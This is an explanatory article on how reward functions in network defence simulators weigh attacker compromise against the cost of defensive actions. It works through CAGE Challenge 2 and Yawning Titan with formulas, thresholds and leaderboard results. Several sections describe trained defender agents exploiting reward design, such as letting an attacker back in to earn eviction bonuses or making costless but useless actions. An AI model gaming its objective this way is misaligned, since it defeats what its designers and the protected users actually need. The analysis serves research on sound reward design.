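# Reward design and operational costs in network defence simulators

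## How network defence simulators score a defender

A network defence gym is a simulated computer network in which a software agent learns, by trial and error, to protect the machines from an attacker. The agent learns in a simulator because it makes more mistakes during training than any operator of a working network could allow. After every round of play, the gym computes a reward, a single number that measures how the defence is going, and training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. The reward has to put the harm from attacks and the harm from the defence on one scale, because an action such as rebuilding a server drives the attacker out but also stops the work of everyone who was using it. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry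 and government, lists the difficulty of expressing security goals as single numbers among the reasons that network defence is harder to fit to reinforcement learning than chess, which fits almost as it stands.

### A network of three hosts

The example here is a small invented firm with three hosts (machines on the network): a laptop, a file server, and an order server through which customers buy. The attacker tries to take over these hosts, and in most simulators it follows a fixed script. Simulated users open files and place orders to represent the firm's ordinary business. The defender is the agent being trained. Much of the literature calls the attacker red, the users green and the defender blue.

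In each time step, the attacker and the defender each take one action while the users go about their work. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, often 100, after which the gym resets the network. The defender can wait, or it can pick one host and inspect it, remove malicious processes from it, restore it to a known clean state, or isolate it from the rest of the network. With three hosts, the defender has thirteen choices at each step.

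In the CAGE Challenge 2 (CAGE 2) gym, the remove action is less disruptive than restore, but it works only while the attacker lacks root access, meaning full administrative control (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). After that, only restore works. An attacker that has broken in needs one more action to gain root access, and that action never fails, so a defender that waits one step may have to use restore.

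The defender never sees the true state of the network. In CAGE 2 it receives four bits per host. Two indicate whether the attacker has scanned the host or broken into it, and two give the attacker's apparent level of access (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*). For our whole firm, the defender would receive twelve bits, some of them possibly wrong, and would have to act on that uncertain information.

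A policy is the rule by which the defender turns observations into actions. Early in training it is close to random. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm compares the total reward that followed each action with its estimate for that situation. Actions that turned out better than estimated become more likely, and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common algorithms in this field, discourages large changes in a single update. With the usual setting, its objective does not improve further if a favoured action's probability rises above 1.2 times its previous value, or if a disfavoured action's probability falls below 0.8 times. Nothing in the procedure refers to security, so the defender learns to abandon the laptop if doing so leads to a higher total.

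### Three kinds of cost in one formula

Most rewards in network defence gyms are special cases or close relatives of this one:

r(t) = − Σ wᵢ·cᵢ(t) − k(a(t)) − Σ dᵢ·uᵢ(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and both sums run over the hosts i. The other symbols are:

- cᵢ(t) is 1 if the attacker holds host i at the end of the step and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the compromise penalty for one step of that.
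- a(t) is the defender's action, and k(a(t)) is the action charge, a fixed amount for each kind of action (usually nothing for waiting).
- uᵢ(t) is the share of host i's work that users could not do during the step, from 0 to 1, and dᵢ is the downtime cost of a full step without the host.

A restore can trigger both the action charge and the downtime cost, so the two are easy to confuse. Only the defender's own actions trigger the action charge, which is the same at any time of day. The downtime cost depends on whether anybody needed the host, and it also counts outages that the attacker causes. A gym without simulated users has little basis for computing the downtime cost. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may succeed at defence but badly disrupt normal traffic.

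Measuring cᵢ(t) at the end of the step is also a choice. If the attacker takes a host and the defender cleans it within the same step, cᵢ(t) is 0 and the defender receives no penalty for the intrusion. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) introduced a separate ground truth score to count such cases.

Recent designs balance security against operational cost in different ways. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) subtracts the attacker's progress, the cost of actions and "collateral disruption" from the defender's score, then adds bonuses for successes such as luring the attacker into a decoy. *DeepStage* (2026) takes a security benefit and subtracts an operational cost multiplied by a weight, λ. It then adjusts the weights on both terms by the stage of the attack, so that disruptive measures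 are penalised less as the attacker nears its goal. *NetForge RL* (2026) uses a lookup table of weights for each scenario, and raw totals from two scenarios are not comparable.

The best policy depends only on the ratios between penalties, so multiplying all of them by ten does not change it. In their 2023 experiments, however, Bates and colleagues found that learning algorithms were sensitive to the absolute size of the penalties as well as their ratios, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different defenders.

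### Discounting a long compromise

Training does not usually maximise the plain sum of rewards. It maximises a discounted sum,

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

in which the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A compromise that costs 1 per step and lasts L steps therefore counts as (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) rather than L. For 100 steps, that comes to 63.4 when γ is 0.99, the value that Bates and colleagues used in 2026 with episodes of that length. When γ is 0.9 it comes to 10.0, and the last fifty steps contribute only 0.05 of this. A defender trained with the lower factor has practically no reason, at the moment of the break-in, to care whether the attacker stays for fifty steps or for a hundred.

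Whether this discounting is reasonable depends on how much time a step represents, as Hicks and colleagues point out. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty loses half its weight after 69 steps. If a step is a minute, that takes a little over an hour, and a data theft that continues overnight counts for almost nothing in the total. With hour-long steps, it takes nearly three days.

### When a restore pays for itself

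Suppose the defender believes that the attacker holds a host with probability p. Restoring it costs K for certain, where K is the action charge plus the downtime cost of the interruption. Leaving it alone costs nothing if the host is clean. If the attacker is there, it costs w per step for the L steps that remain, or w·A after discounting, with A = (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ). Restoring is the cheaper choice when

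p·w·A > K, that is, when p > K/(w·A).

This rule assumes that the restore works at once, that the attacker neither returns nor spreads, and that the defender decides only once. The table applies the rule to the invented firm with 20 steps left and γ at 0.99, so A is 18.2. Each restore has an action charge of 5, plus a downtime cost of 0.5 for the laptop, 1 for the file server or 3 for the order server.

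| Host | Compromise penalty per step (w) | Full cost of a restore (K) | Loss if the attacker stays (w·A) | Restore when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 | never |
| File server | 1 | 6 | 18.2 | 0.33 |
| Order server | 2 | 8 | 36.4 | 0.22 |

Interrupting the order server carries the largest penalty, yet restoring it is worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion than for any other host. Restoring the laptop is not worthwhile even when the attacker is certainly on it, because the flat penalty of 5 exceeds any loss the attacker can cause there.

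That conclusion about the laptop is premature because attackers use laptops to reach servers. If an attacker left on the laptop has an even chance of causing a further loss of 10 on the file server, the expected loss rises from 3.6 to 8.6, and restoring the laptop is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.64. In a larger network, these knock-on losses soon become impossible to work out by hand, which is much of the reason for training a policy.

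The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the attacker breaks back into a clean order server with probability one fifth at every step, a restore keeps the attacker out only briefly, and the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.84. Lowering γ to 0.9 instead roughly doubles the threshold, from 0.22 to 0.46. With five steps left in the episode it is 0.82, and with four or fewer no evidence would justify a restore. This last effect is an artefact of ending the episode at step 100, since a real firm would keep operating.

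Threshold rules of this kind have a formal basis. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) treat recovery as the machine replacement problem of operations research, which is deciding when to replace a machine whose wear is hidden. In their model, a recovery costs 1, each step of waiting on a compromised server costs η (at least 1), and waiting on a healthy one costs nothing. The controller receives only alerts, from which it computes the probability of compromise. They proved that, under mild conditions on the attack and the alerts, some optimal policy recovers the server exactly when that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, for much the same reason that restores lose their value near the end of an episode. A learned policy may not find the threshold precisely. With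 a compulsory recovery every five steps, PPO reached an average cost of 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the exact solution.

Rewards and penalties also set thresholds for other actions. In the ransomware scenario of *NetForge RL*, the defender gains 5 for isolating a compromised host and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Ignoring the penalty for the action itself and any later effects, isolation has a positive expected reward when p, the probability that the host is compromised, exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Doppalapudi and colleagues subtract 10 for isolating a clean host and 1 for the action, and award 15 for blocking the attacker's movement to another host. If isolating a compromised host always earned that award, the threshold would be 0.44. A defender in *NetForge RL* can therefore make many more needless isolations and still gain reward overall, whether or not the designers intended this.

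### Restores that cost nothing, and restores that cost too much

If K is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any suspicion justifies a restore. Noisy alerts nearly always leave some suspicion, so the defender does best by restoring the host with the highest expected loss at every step of the episode. The order server could spend most of its time rebooting without affecting the total reward, because the reward has no term for customers who cannot buy.

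A positive reset cost changes this sharply when the defender can see the system's state. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) analyses a system with three states (normal, under attack, failed) and perfect detectors. Resetting even in the normal state incurs the full reset cost at every step. Resetting only when an attack begins incurs an average of q/(1 + q) times that cost per step, where q is the chance that an attack starts. If q is one tenth, this is an eleventh as much, so constant resetting is never best. A journal rejected the paper in 2010 as too simplified to be of practical use. The objection is fair with regard to the perfect detectors, but the arithmetic is sound. When the reset cost is zero, the two policies tie, and a defender whose imperfect alerts may miss the start of an attack has every reason to reset constantly.

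The opposite failure occurs when K exceeds w·A, and the defender scores best by letting the attacker continue. For the order server, this happens above a total cost of 36.4. As a flat restore cost rises, restoring stops being worthwhile first on the hosts with the smallest penalties, which are often the user machines where intrusions start. Between the extremes, the cost sets how much suspicion warrants an interruption. Halving the full cost of restoring the order server from 8 to 4 halves the required suspicion from 0.22 to 0.11.

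Lee, Fan and colleagues weighed attack damage against the cost of responding in 2002, before the gyms existed. Their paper, *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, separated the damage cost of an attack, the response cost of acting on an alarm, and the operational cost of the computing needed for detection. They set the damage cost at 100 for an attacker gaining root access, against a response cost of 40 or 60, and at 2 for a probe of the network, against a response cost of 5 or 7. Their system responded only if the damage cost was at least the response cost, so it logged probes without responding to them. False alarms carried an extra penalty for disrupting legitimate users. On recorded traffic from a simulated military network, never responding would have cost 38,256 units, and perfect detection with this rule would have cost 24,046. Six detection models that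 followed the rule cost between 24,646 and 25,776; the same models cost between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to every alarm. The team warned that such costs differ from site to site and that forcing them into one unit is often misleading. One of their remedies was to decide first which attacks to ignore and then choose a response cost high enough to produce that decision, which means the cost reflects a judgement already made. Their rule considered each alarm separately, whereas a gym's reward has to cover a whole sequence of moves.

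### Dense and sparse rewards

The formula with three kinds of cost is a dense reward, which means it combines many penalties and gives a signal at most steps. A sparse reward gives a signal only in one or two defined states. For the three-host firm, it might be +1 for each step that ends with the attacker controlling no hosts, and 0 otherwise.

The usual argument for dense rewards is that they speed up training, since an agent that learns nothing until it happens on a rare success may train for a very long time. Bates and colleagues object in their 2026 paper that dense rewards draw "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between network states and actions. The invented values above contain several such equivalences; for example, before discounting, one restore of the file server equals six steps of compromise on that server or thirty on the laptop.

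A defender can receive a sparse reward often. Episodes in a gym start with the network clean or nearly clean, so the defender can collect its +1 from the beginning and lose it when something goes wrong. A reward of −1 for the state in which every host is compromised works much less well, because a defender reaches that state less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from. However, the +1 reward includes no penalty for restoring, so by the break-even rule it favours constant restoring wherever frequent restores keep the network clean.

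Papers use the labels "sparse" and "dense" inconsistently. Bates and colleagues described the CAGE 2 penalties as sparse in 2023 but classed the same reward as dense in 2026. The later usage matches the definitions used here.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy alone

Designers often want a simple objective plus some hints that speed up learning. Adding such hints is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every move. If it also earns a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back earn a net 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle then scores more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. The slides also quote a real case from 1998,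 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Suppose the firm's designer adds a bonus of 10 points each time the defender evicts the attacker from the file server. The defender loses 1 point for letting the attacker in for a step and 6 for the restore, so it gains 3 points from each round of break-in and eviction. If the attacker returns promptly, the defender scores higher by letting it in repeatedly than by keeping it out.

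Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each move from s to a new state s′ the amount

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy then stays the best. In the firm, let Φ be −10 for each host that the attacker holds. With γ at 0.99, the break-in now subtracts an extra 9.9 from the reward, and the eviction one step later adds 10, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the two changes cancel. More generally, the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it, so the discounted extra rewards over an episode of N steps sum to γᴺ·Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first.

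The starting term is harmless because no action affects it, but Grześ showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the final term can change which action is best. This matters in gyms because their episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. In the last step, restoring the file server subtracts 6 from the reward to avoid a penalty of 1, which is never worthwhile. If the potential of −10 still applies to the final state, the restore avoids a further loss of 9.9 and becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 0.55. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

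*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. A penalty for restoring a host is of this other kind. Restoring a clean host and waiting can leave the network in the same state, so a potential-based bonus is the same for both, but the penalty applies only to the restore. The penalty is therefore part of the objective the designer has set for the defender, not just a hint that speeds up training.

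Potential-based bonuses remain little tested in network defence. In 2026 Bates and colleagues called it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network. The bonuses cancel out regardless of what the defender sees, so a simulator could compute Φ from its own complete record of the hosts without changing the ranking of policies. Choosing a potential that helps is harder, and a defender that keeps learning in a real network would have no such record.

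## CAGE Challenge 2: a fixed charge for every restore

The most widely used penalties in this field come from CAGE Challenge 2, a competition that invited teams to submit defenders for a simulated factory network. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, released it in April 2022. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* set a deadline of 11 July, and TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page names CardiffUni, from Cardiff University, as the winner. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, called the challenge a standard benchmark and counted more than 30 methods tested on it. The penalties predate CAGE Challenge 2, as Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same four penalties and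 a network of the same size in the first CAGE challenge, which began in August 2021.

### A factory network with thirteen hosts

The simulated network belongs to a manufacturing plant. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its layout as three subnets separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five hosts, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, on which production depends. User hosts cannot connect directly to the operational subnet, so an attacker has to take over enterprise servers first. A developer guide from the Alan Turing Institute, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page, gives the shortest route as one user host, two enterprise servers, then the operational server.

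Each episode begins with the attacker in full control of one user host, User 0, which the defender can never clean. Foley and colleagues explain that this prevents trivial defences. Otherwise, a defender could win by restoring one machine at the start.

The organisers wrote three attackers. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to discover the layout, and it tries to take full control of every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender reacts when there is no attack. A defender might well react, because the simulated users set off false alarms. These alarms are the users' only effect in the gym as described in *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022).

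Wolk and colleagues also point out that Meander does not break into the same host twice, except after a failed attempt, even if the defender has cleaned that host in the meantime. A restore therefore lasts longer against Meander than against an attacker free to return, so the break-even threshold for restoring is lower.

The defender chooses among 145 actions. It can wait, monitor the whole network, or apply one of eleven actions to one of the 13 hosts: analyse it, remove malicious processes, restore it, or install one of eight decoys, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. It cannot isolate a host. Both sides choose at the same time, and the Turing Institute guide lists which action prevails when two conflict. If the attacker escalates to root access just as the defender removes malicious processes, the escalation succeeds. If the defender restores the host instead, the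 restore succeeds. Restoring carries a larger penalty than removing, but it is therefore safer when the attacker moves quickly.

### Four penalties and their exchange rates

Kiely and colleagues, from the Australian defence agency that helped to create the challenge, give the reward for one step as

R = −0.1·(H − 1) − S − B − 10·I

with these terms:

- H is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access. The formula subtracts 1 because the attacker always holds User 0.
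- S is the number of servers on which the attacker has root access.
- B is 1 if the defender restores a host in that step, and 0 otherwise.
- I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server in that step (the "impact" action), and 0 otherwise.

The operational hosts count as ordinary hosts, at 0.1 each. The best possible score is 0, which is possible only if the attacker never gains root access beyond User 0 and the defender never restores anything.

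In the notation of the general formula, the compromise penalty w is 0.1 or 1, and the action charge k is 1 for a restore and 0 for everything else. The impact term is a kind of downtime penalty, but it applies only to outages the attacker causes. There is no penalty while the attacker has only ordinary user access, so a defender that removes the attacker before it escalates loses no points.

With these penalties, one restore counts as much as ten steps of a compromised user host, one step of a compromised server, or a tenth of a step of disruption on the operational server. Suppose 20 steps remain and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the example of the three-host firm. If the attacker could not spread, restoring a user host would be worthwhile only when the probability of compromise exceeded 0.55, and restoring a server only when it exceeded 0.055. With ten or fewer steps left, the penalty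 for restoring a user host would exceed the penalty avoided on that host, even if it were certainly compromised.

As with the laptop in the three-host firm, the risk of spread strengthens the case for restoring a user host. A disrupted operational server loses the defender 11 points per step, 10 for the disruption and 1 for the compromise. If leaving the attacker on a user host adds a one-in-eleven chance of a single such step, the expected loss equals the 1-point charge for a restore. User hosts matter in CAGE 2 mainly because they give the attacker a route to the servers, so the 0.1-point penalty for a compromised user host is a poor guide to how hard a defender should work to keep them clean.

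The impact term dominates the organisers' baseline scores, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce. A defender that does nothing against B-line scores −480 over 50 steps and −1,134 over 100, so it loses about 13.1 points in each of the later steps. The formula gives the same figure when the attacker controls one user host, two enterprise servers and the operational server, and the disruption penalty is added. Disruption alone accounts for roughly three quarters of that loss.

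A defender that restores a host at every step of a 100-step episode loses 100 points in charges, even if the network stays clean. The organisers tested a simple rule that responds to the latest alert, with restore as its only countermeasure. It scored −184 against B-line and −193 against Meander. Restore charges account for at most 100 points of each loss, so the attacker's presence accounts for at least 84 points against B-line and 93 against Meander.

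The winning defender lost about 14 points over 100 steps against B-line, so it can have restored hosts at most about 14 times per episode on average. A policy that restored a host at every step and lost no other points would match that score only if the charge fell from 1 to about 0.14, but that reduction would also improve the winner's score.

### What the fixed charge leaves out

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) describes the charge as simulating the effect of disruption in an operational system, and Bates and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it reflects disruption to users' ordinary work. But the charge is 1 on every host, so it is the same for restoring a user's machine as for restoring the server that keeps the factory running.

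The inconsistency is clearest for the operational server. The defender loses 10 points if the attacker stops the server's service for a step, but only 1 if it interrupts the same service itself by restoring the server. Some difference is defensible, since a planned interruption may be shorter and safer than a hostile one, but the simulation measures neither outage, so the factor of ten is the designers' judgement.

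Hammar and colleagues describe the defender's task as balancing useful service to clients against the cost of attacks, and note that a restore temporarily disrupts a host's service. However, no term in the reward measures how many clients are turned away or how much work is interrupted.

The defender loses no points for any other defensive action, even if it fills the network with decoys or stops processes on a clean host at every step. On a real network, repeatedly stopping processes might interrupt somebody's work, and a decoy takes effort to install and maintain. The penalty for restores therefore pushes the defender towards unpenalised actions, whether or not they would cause problems on a real network.

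The software did not always apply the formula as written. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), who released a repaired version of the gym called *CybORG++*, reported that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the compromise penalty, so some attacks lowered the defender's score less than the formula implies. According to the Turing Institute guide, the code applies the impact penalty until the defender restores the operational server, whereas Kiely and colleagues' formula applies it for each successful disruption. The scripted attackers keep repeating the disruption, so the two rules would rarely give different scores, but they could for an attacker that did not repeat it.

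### Scores on the leaderboard

Every entry played 1,000 episodes against each attacker at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps). The organisers ranked entries by the sum of their nine average scores. The table gives average scores for the 100-step episodes. The first four rows are the organisers' baselines, reported by Wolk and colleagues. The other rows are the midpoints of 95% confidence intervals published by Kiely and colleagues.

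| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134 | −972 |
| Acts at random | −727 | −566 |
| Restores in response to alerts | −184 | −193 |
| Organisers' PPO agent | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| First place (Cardiff) | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Second place (Wolk and colleagues) | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Weakest listed entry against Meander | −24.0 | −67.9 |

In Cardiff's hierarchical entry, a selector identifies the attacker and passes control to a defender trained against it. Identifying the attacker is not very hard, because Foley and colleagues, whose team came third, found that any attacker that scans two different hosts within the first four steps must be Meander. The second-place entry chose each action by a vote among 37 trained networks, and did better than Cardiff's against B-line but worse against Meander.

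The top scores were close. Cardiff's total was −54.57, and the entries in third, fourth and fifth place scored −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46. Cardiff's lead over third place equals the penalty for about two and a half restores, over six episodes and 360 steps with an active attacker. Differences this small can decide a competition, but they are weak evidence of which defender a factory should choose.

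Almost every entry scored exactly 0 against the idle attacker, which suggests that the defenders did not restore anything in response to false alarms. Kiely and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the defenders recognised that there was no threat. However, a defender that never acts also scores 0, as does one that analyses hosts, stops processes and installs decoys throughout the episode, because these actions carry no penalty.

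Defenders with similar scores behaved very differently. Cardiff's defender relied on analysing hosts and removing the attacker before it could escalate, while the second- and third-place entries relied on decoys. The defender can install a decoy in one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two steps to discover that it is fake. Kiely and colleagues found that Cardiff's defender also used decoys more in short episodes and turned to analysis and removal in longer ones. The second-place defender concentrated on one type of decoy against B-line, but against Meander it spread several types across the network and restored more often.

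These strategies could affect factory employees quite differently. One keeps stopping processes on working machines, while the other fills the network with fake services that employees may never notice. The reward includes no penalty for either, so the leaderboard scores don't reflect this difference.

High scores also depended on the exact network and attackers. Wolk and colleagues swapped the operating systems of two enterprise servers and reran their defenders without retraining. The total score of their second-place entry fell from −57 to −172, probably because its decoys no longer suited the machines. The rule that restores in response to alerts had a far worse score to begin with, but that score changed by only a few per cent. The team then let Meander break into the same host repeatedly, which made it less efficient because it wasted moves on hosts it already held. The second-place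 entry's score over 100 steps still fell from −19.5 to −26.8, because the defenders had learned, among other things, that Meander seldom returns to a host.

### Changing the penalties and retraining the winner

In 2023 Bates and colleagues tested how much the particular reward values matter. They started from Cardiff's winning defender but had to retrain it, because the organisers had fixed two bugs in the gym after the deadline. One had made an exploit fail on two user hosts, and the other had falsely shown every host as scanned at the start. With the bugs fixed and the defender retrained, its six scores against the active attackers added up to −59.3 instead of −54.6, a drop nearly twice its lead over third place.

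The team then changed the penalties. For each setting and each active attacker, they trained 15 defenders from scratch for 75,000 episodes apiece. The defenders learned from the altered penalties, but the gym also recorded their scores under the original formula, and the table reports those scores. In the last two settings, the defender received a small bonus whenever its reward would otherwise have been 0.

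| Penalties used in training | Values | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 1, 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten | 1, 10, 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Uneven | 0.1, 10, 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Original, with a bonus of 0.1 | 0.1, 1, 10 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Original, with a bonus of 1 | 0.1, 1, 10 | −15.8 | −17.2 |

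None of the rescaled penalties changed the final score against B-line by a statistically significant amount, though the two larger scales sped up training over the first 10,000 episodes. B-line goes through one user host and then heads for the servers, so the penalty for a user host has little influence on the result as long as the penalties for servers and disruption remain large.

Against Meander, the uneven scale lowered the score from −17.0 to −42.2. It differs from the scale on which everything is ten times larger only in the penalty for a compromised user host, which is 0.1 instead of 1, so that change accounts for the drop of about 25 points. The published list of values does not separate restores from compromised servers, since both originally had a penalty of 1. If the restore penalty also rose to 10, one restore equalled 100 steps of a compromised user host, the length of a whole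 episode. A defender trained on those values would have no reason to restore a user host except to protect a server.

The pattern over time fits this explanation. After 30 steps, the defenders trained on the uneven scale were only about 1.2 points behind the baseline. Between the 50-step and 100-step scores, they lost about 0.52 points per step, compared with 0.16 for the baseline. A defender would lose 0.4 points per step if the attacker held all four of the user hosts that the defender can clean. The defenders may have been giving up the user subnet and guarding the servers, which is roughly what the uneven penalties encouraged. Bates and colleagues did not report which hosts were compromised, so this is a guess.

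If the guess is right, the −42.2 reflects a mismatch between the priorities the defenders trained on and those used to score them, rather than a failure to learn. The score shows only that they did worse under the original penalties. An organisation that cared ten times less about user hosts might have been satisfied with them.

Dividing every penalty by ten, the smallest scale tested, does not change the best policy, yet the score against Meander fell to −43.7, so the problem must lie in the learning. Bates and colleagues suggest that such small and infrequent penalties give too weak a signal. Another possible contributor is a term in the training objective that rewards the defender for varying its choices. The weight on that term stayed at 0.01 throughout, so unless the software rescales rewards before using them, dividing the penalties by ten makes variety count ten times as much relative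 to them. A poor score after a change of penalty weights can therefore come from new priorities, worse training, or both, and the final score does not show which.

The bonuses make restoring a user host worthwhile with fewer steps remaining. With a bonus of 1 for each clean and quiet step, the first compromised user host reduces the defender's reward by 1.1 per step, which is the 0.1 penalty plus the lost bonus. A restore reduces it by 2, because the defender loses one bonus in addition to the fixed charge of 1. Ignoring any spread of the attack, restoring a user host therefore increases the total reward if at least two steps remain, compared with eleven under the original reward scheme. With a bonus of 0.1, at least six steps must remain.

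Despite this large change in the case for restoring, the scores barely moved. The smaller bonus improved the score against B-line by half a point, and the larger one lowered it against Meander by a fifth of a point. The most likely reason is that good defenders in CAGE 2 seldom have to decide whether to restore a host. They keep most user hosts clean with decoys and removals, which carry no penalty with or without the bonus. Bates and colleagues also checked whether defenders had learned to exploit the bonus, for instance by avoiding scans of hosts that might turn out to be compromised, and found no sign of it.

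None of these settings varied the restore penalty by itself, and the published results do not include the number of restores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 1 was a sensible penalty, or what defenders would have done at 0.5 or 5. It also used only one learning algorithm, with settings that suited the original penalties. Bates and colleagues used the gym again in 2026 and found that much simpler rewards could produce more effective defenders that still used costly actions sparingly.

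### How the defenders used free and charged actions

Because scores alone could not show whether the charge made defenders careful, Wolk and colleagues counted mistakes over 100-step episodes against the two active attackers. Their six entries restored a clean host between 0.2 and 0.6 times per episode on average, even though their scores differed widely. They tried to remove an attacker from a clean host up to 6.3 times per episode. The team suspects that every defender learned to avoid needless restores because of the charge. The contrast with removals, which are free, supports this, although a needless removal would also do less harm than a needless restore on a real network.

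In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed two of the submitted defenders step by step: Cardiff's winning entry and one from Mindrake, the Turing Institute team that had won the first challenge. They reduced the record of each episode to a few events, such as a break-in or the clearing of a host, and checked whether each action had changed anything. The defenders usually cleared a host within one or two steps of a break-in, which is very good by the reward's measure.

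The same analysis found that about 56% of the actions by Cardiff's defender were removals, and that very few of them had any effect. This is partly because removals carry no penalty, so a defender that makes a useless one loses only the chance to do something else. A software fault may explain more of it. According to the Turing Institute guide on Ecosyste.ms, the original gym reported every removal as successful, whether or not it had worked. Foley and colleagues had given their defenders an extra input to show whether the previous action had succeeded, but that input would have carried no information after a removal.

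Claypoole and colleagues found that 65 to 70% of restores hit hosts where a removal would have been enough. Together with Wolk and colleagues' counts, this suggests that the charge discouraged restores on clean hosts far better than on compromised hosts that needed only a removal. Some of these restores may have been reasonable precautions against an escalation in the same step, since a restore deducts only 1 point, while losing a server deducts 1 point per step.

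Decoys reduced the need for restores. Some exploits give the attacker root access immediately, after which removal is useless. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of these exploits. A defender with well-placed decoys therefore incurs fewer restore penalties, which helps explain how the decoy strategies kept up with Cardiff's analysis and removal.

Claypoole and colleagues also questioned the realism of the challenge, including its fixed penalty for restores, which is the same however many users are affected. The behaviour they recorded gives this criticism some support. The winning defender spent more than half its time stopping processes, mostly to no purpose, and the reward did not measure any inconvenience to those machines' users. CAGE Challenge 4 addressed part of the criticism by tying penalties to the work that simulated users fail to complete.

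## Yawning Titan: when restoring at every step is the best policy

CAGE 2 is too large for anyone to work out its best policy by hand. Yawning Titan is a much simpler gym, and in one of its settings basic arithmetic shows that the best policy is to restore the same host at every step. Trained defenders found that policy every time under some rewards and rarely under others.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) oversees Yawning Titan and made it public in July 2022. The page that accompanies the code, Dstl's *YAWNING TITAN* (2022), lists "Simplicity over complexity" first among the gym's aims. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of hosts and connections. Hosts have no operating systems or passwords, and the only players are one attacker and one defender. Each host has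 a vulnerability score v between 0 and 1, and the attacker has a skill s. An ordinary attack succeeds with probability s²/(s + 1 − v), so an attacker with a skill of 0.25 needs four attempts on average to take a host with v = 1, and an attacker with a skill of 1 always takes such a host on the first attempt.

### Ten restores for one isolation

In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues list the main values of the gym's own reward, taken from its public code:

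| Action or state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Restore a host | −1 |
| Remove the attacker without restoring | −0.5 |
| Reduce a host's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 times the reduction |
| Isolate a host | −10 |
| Reconnect a host | 0 |
| Add a deceptive host | −8 |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| More than 30% of hosts compromised | −1 per compromised host |

This arithmetic uses only the listed values, and the full reward function has further rules. In a network of ten hosts, the defender incurs no penalty when the attacker holds three, and earns 0.5 per step for doing nothing. If the attacker compromises a fourth host, the penalty rises to 4 points per step.

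Isolating a host carries a penalty of 10, the same as ten restores, but the penalty applies only once and the isolation lasts until the defender reverses it. A restore clears a host only once. Suppose the attacker enters a line of ten hosts at one end and returns at every step. Restoring the entry host n times gives −n. Isolating it once and then doing nothing gives −10 + 0.5(n − 1), because the attacker can never hold more than one of the ten hosts. The two are equal at seven steps. Over 100 steps, constant restoring gives −100 and the single isolation gives +39.5, even though the entry host is cut off from its neighbours almost throughout. The ten-to-one ratio therefore discourages short isolations and encourages long ones, which is roughly the opposite of what an operator worried about lost service would want.

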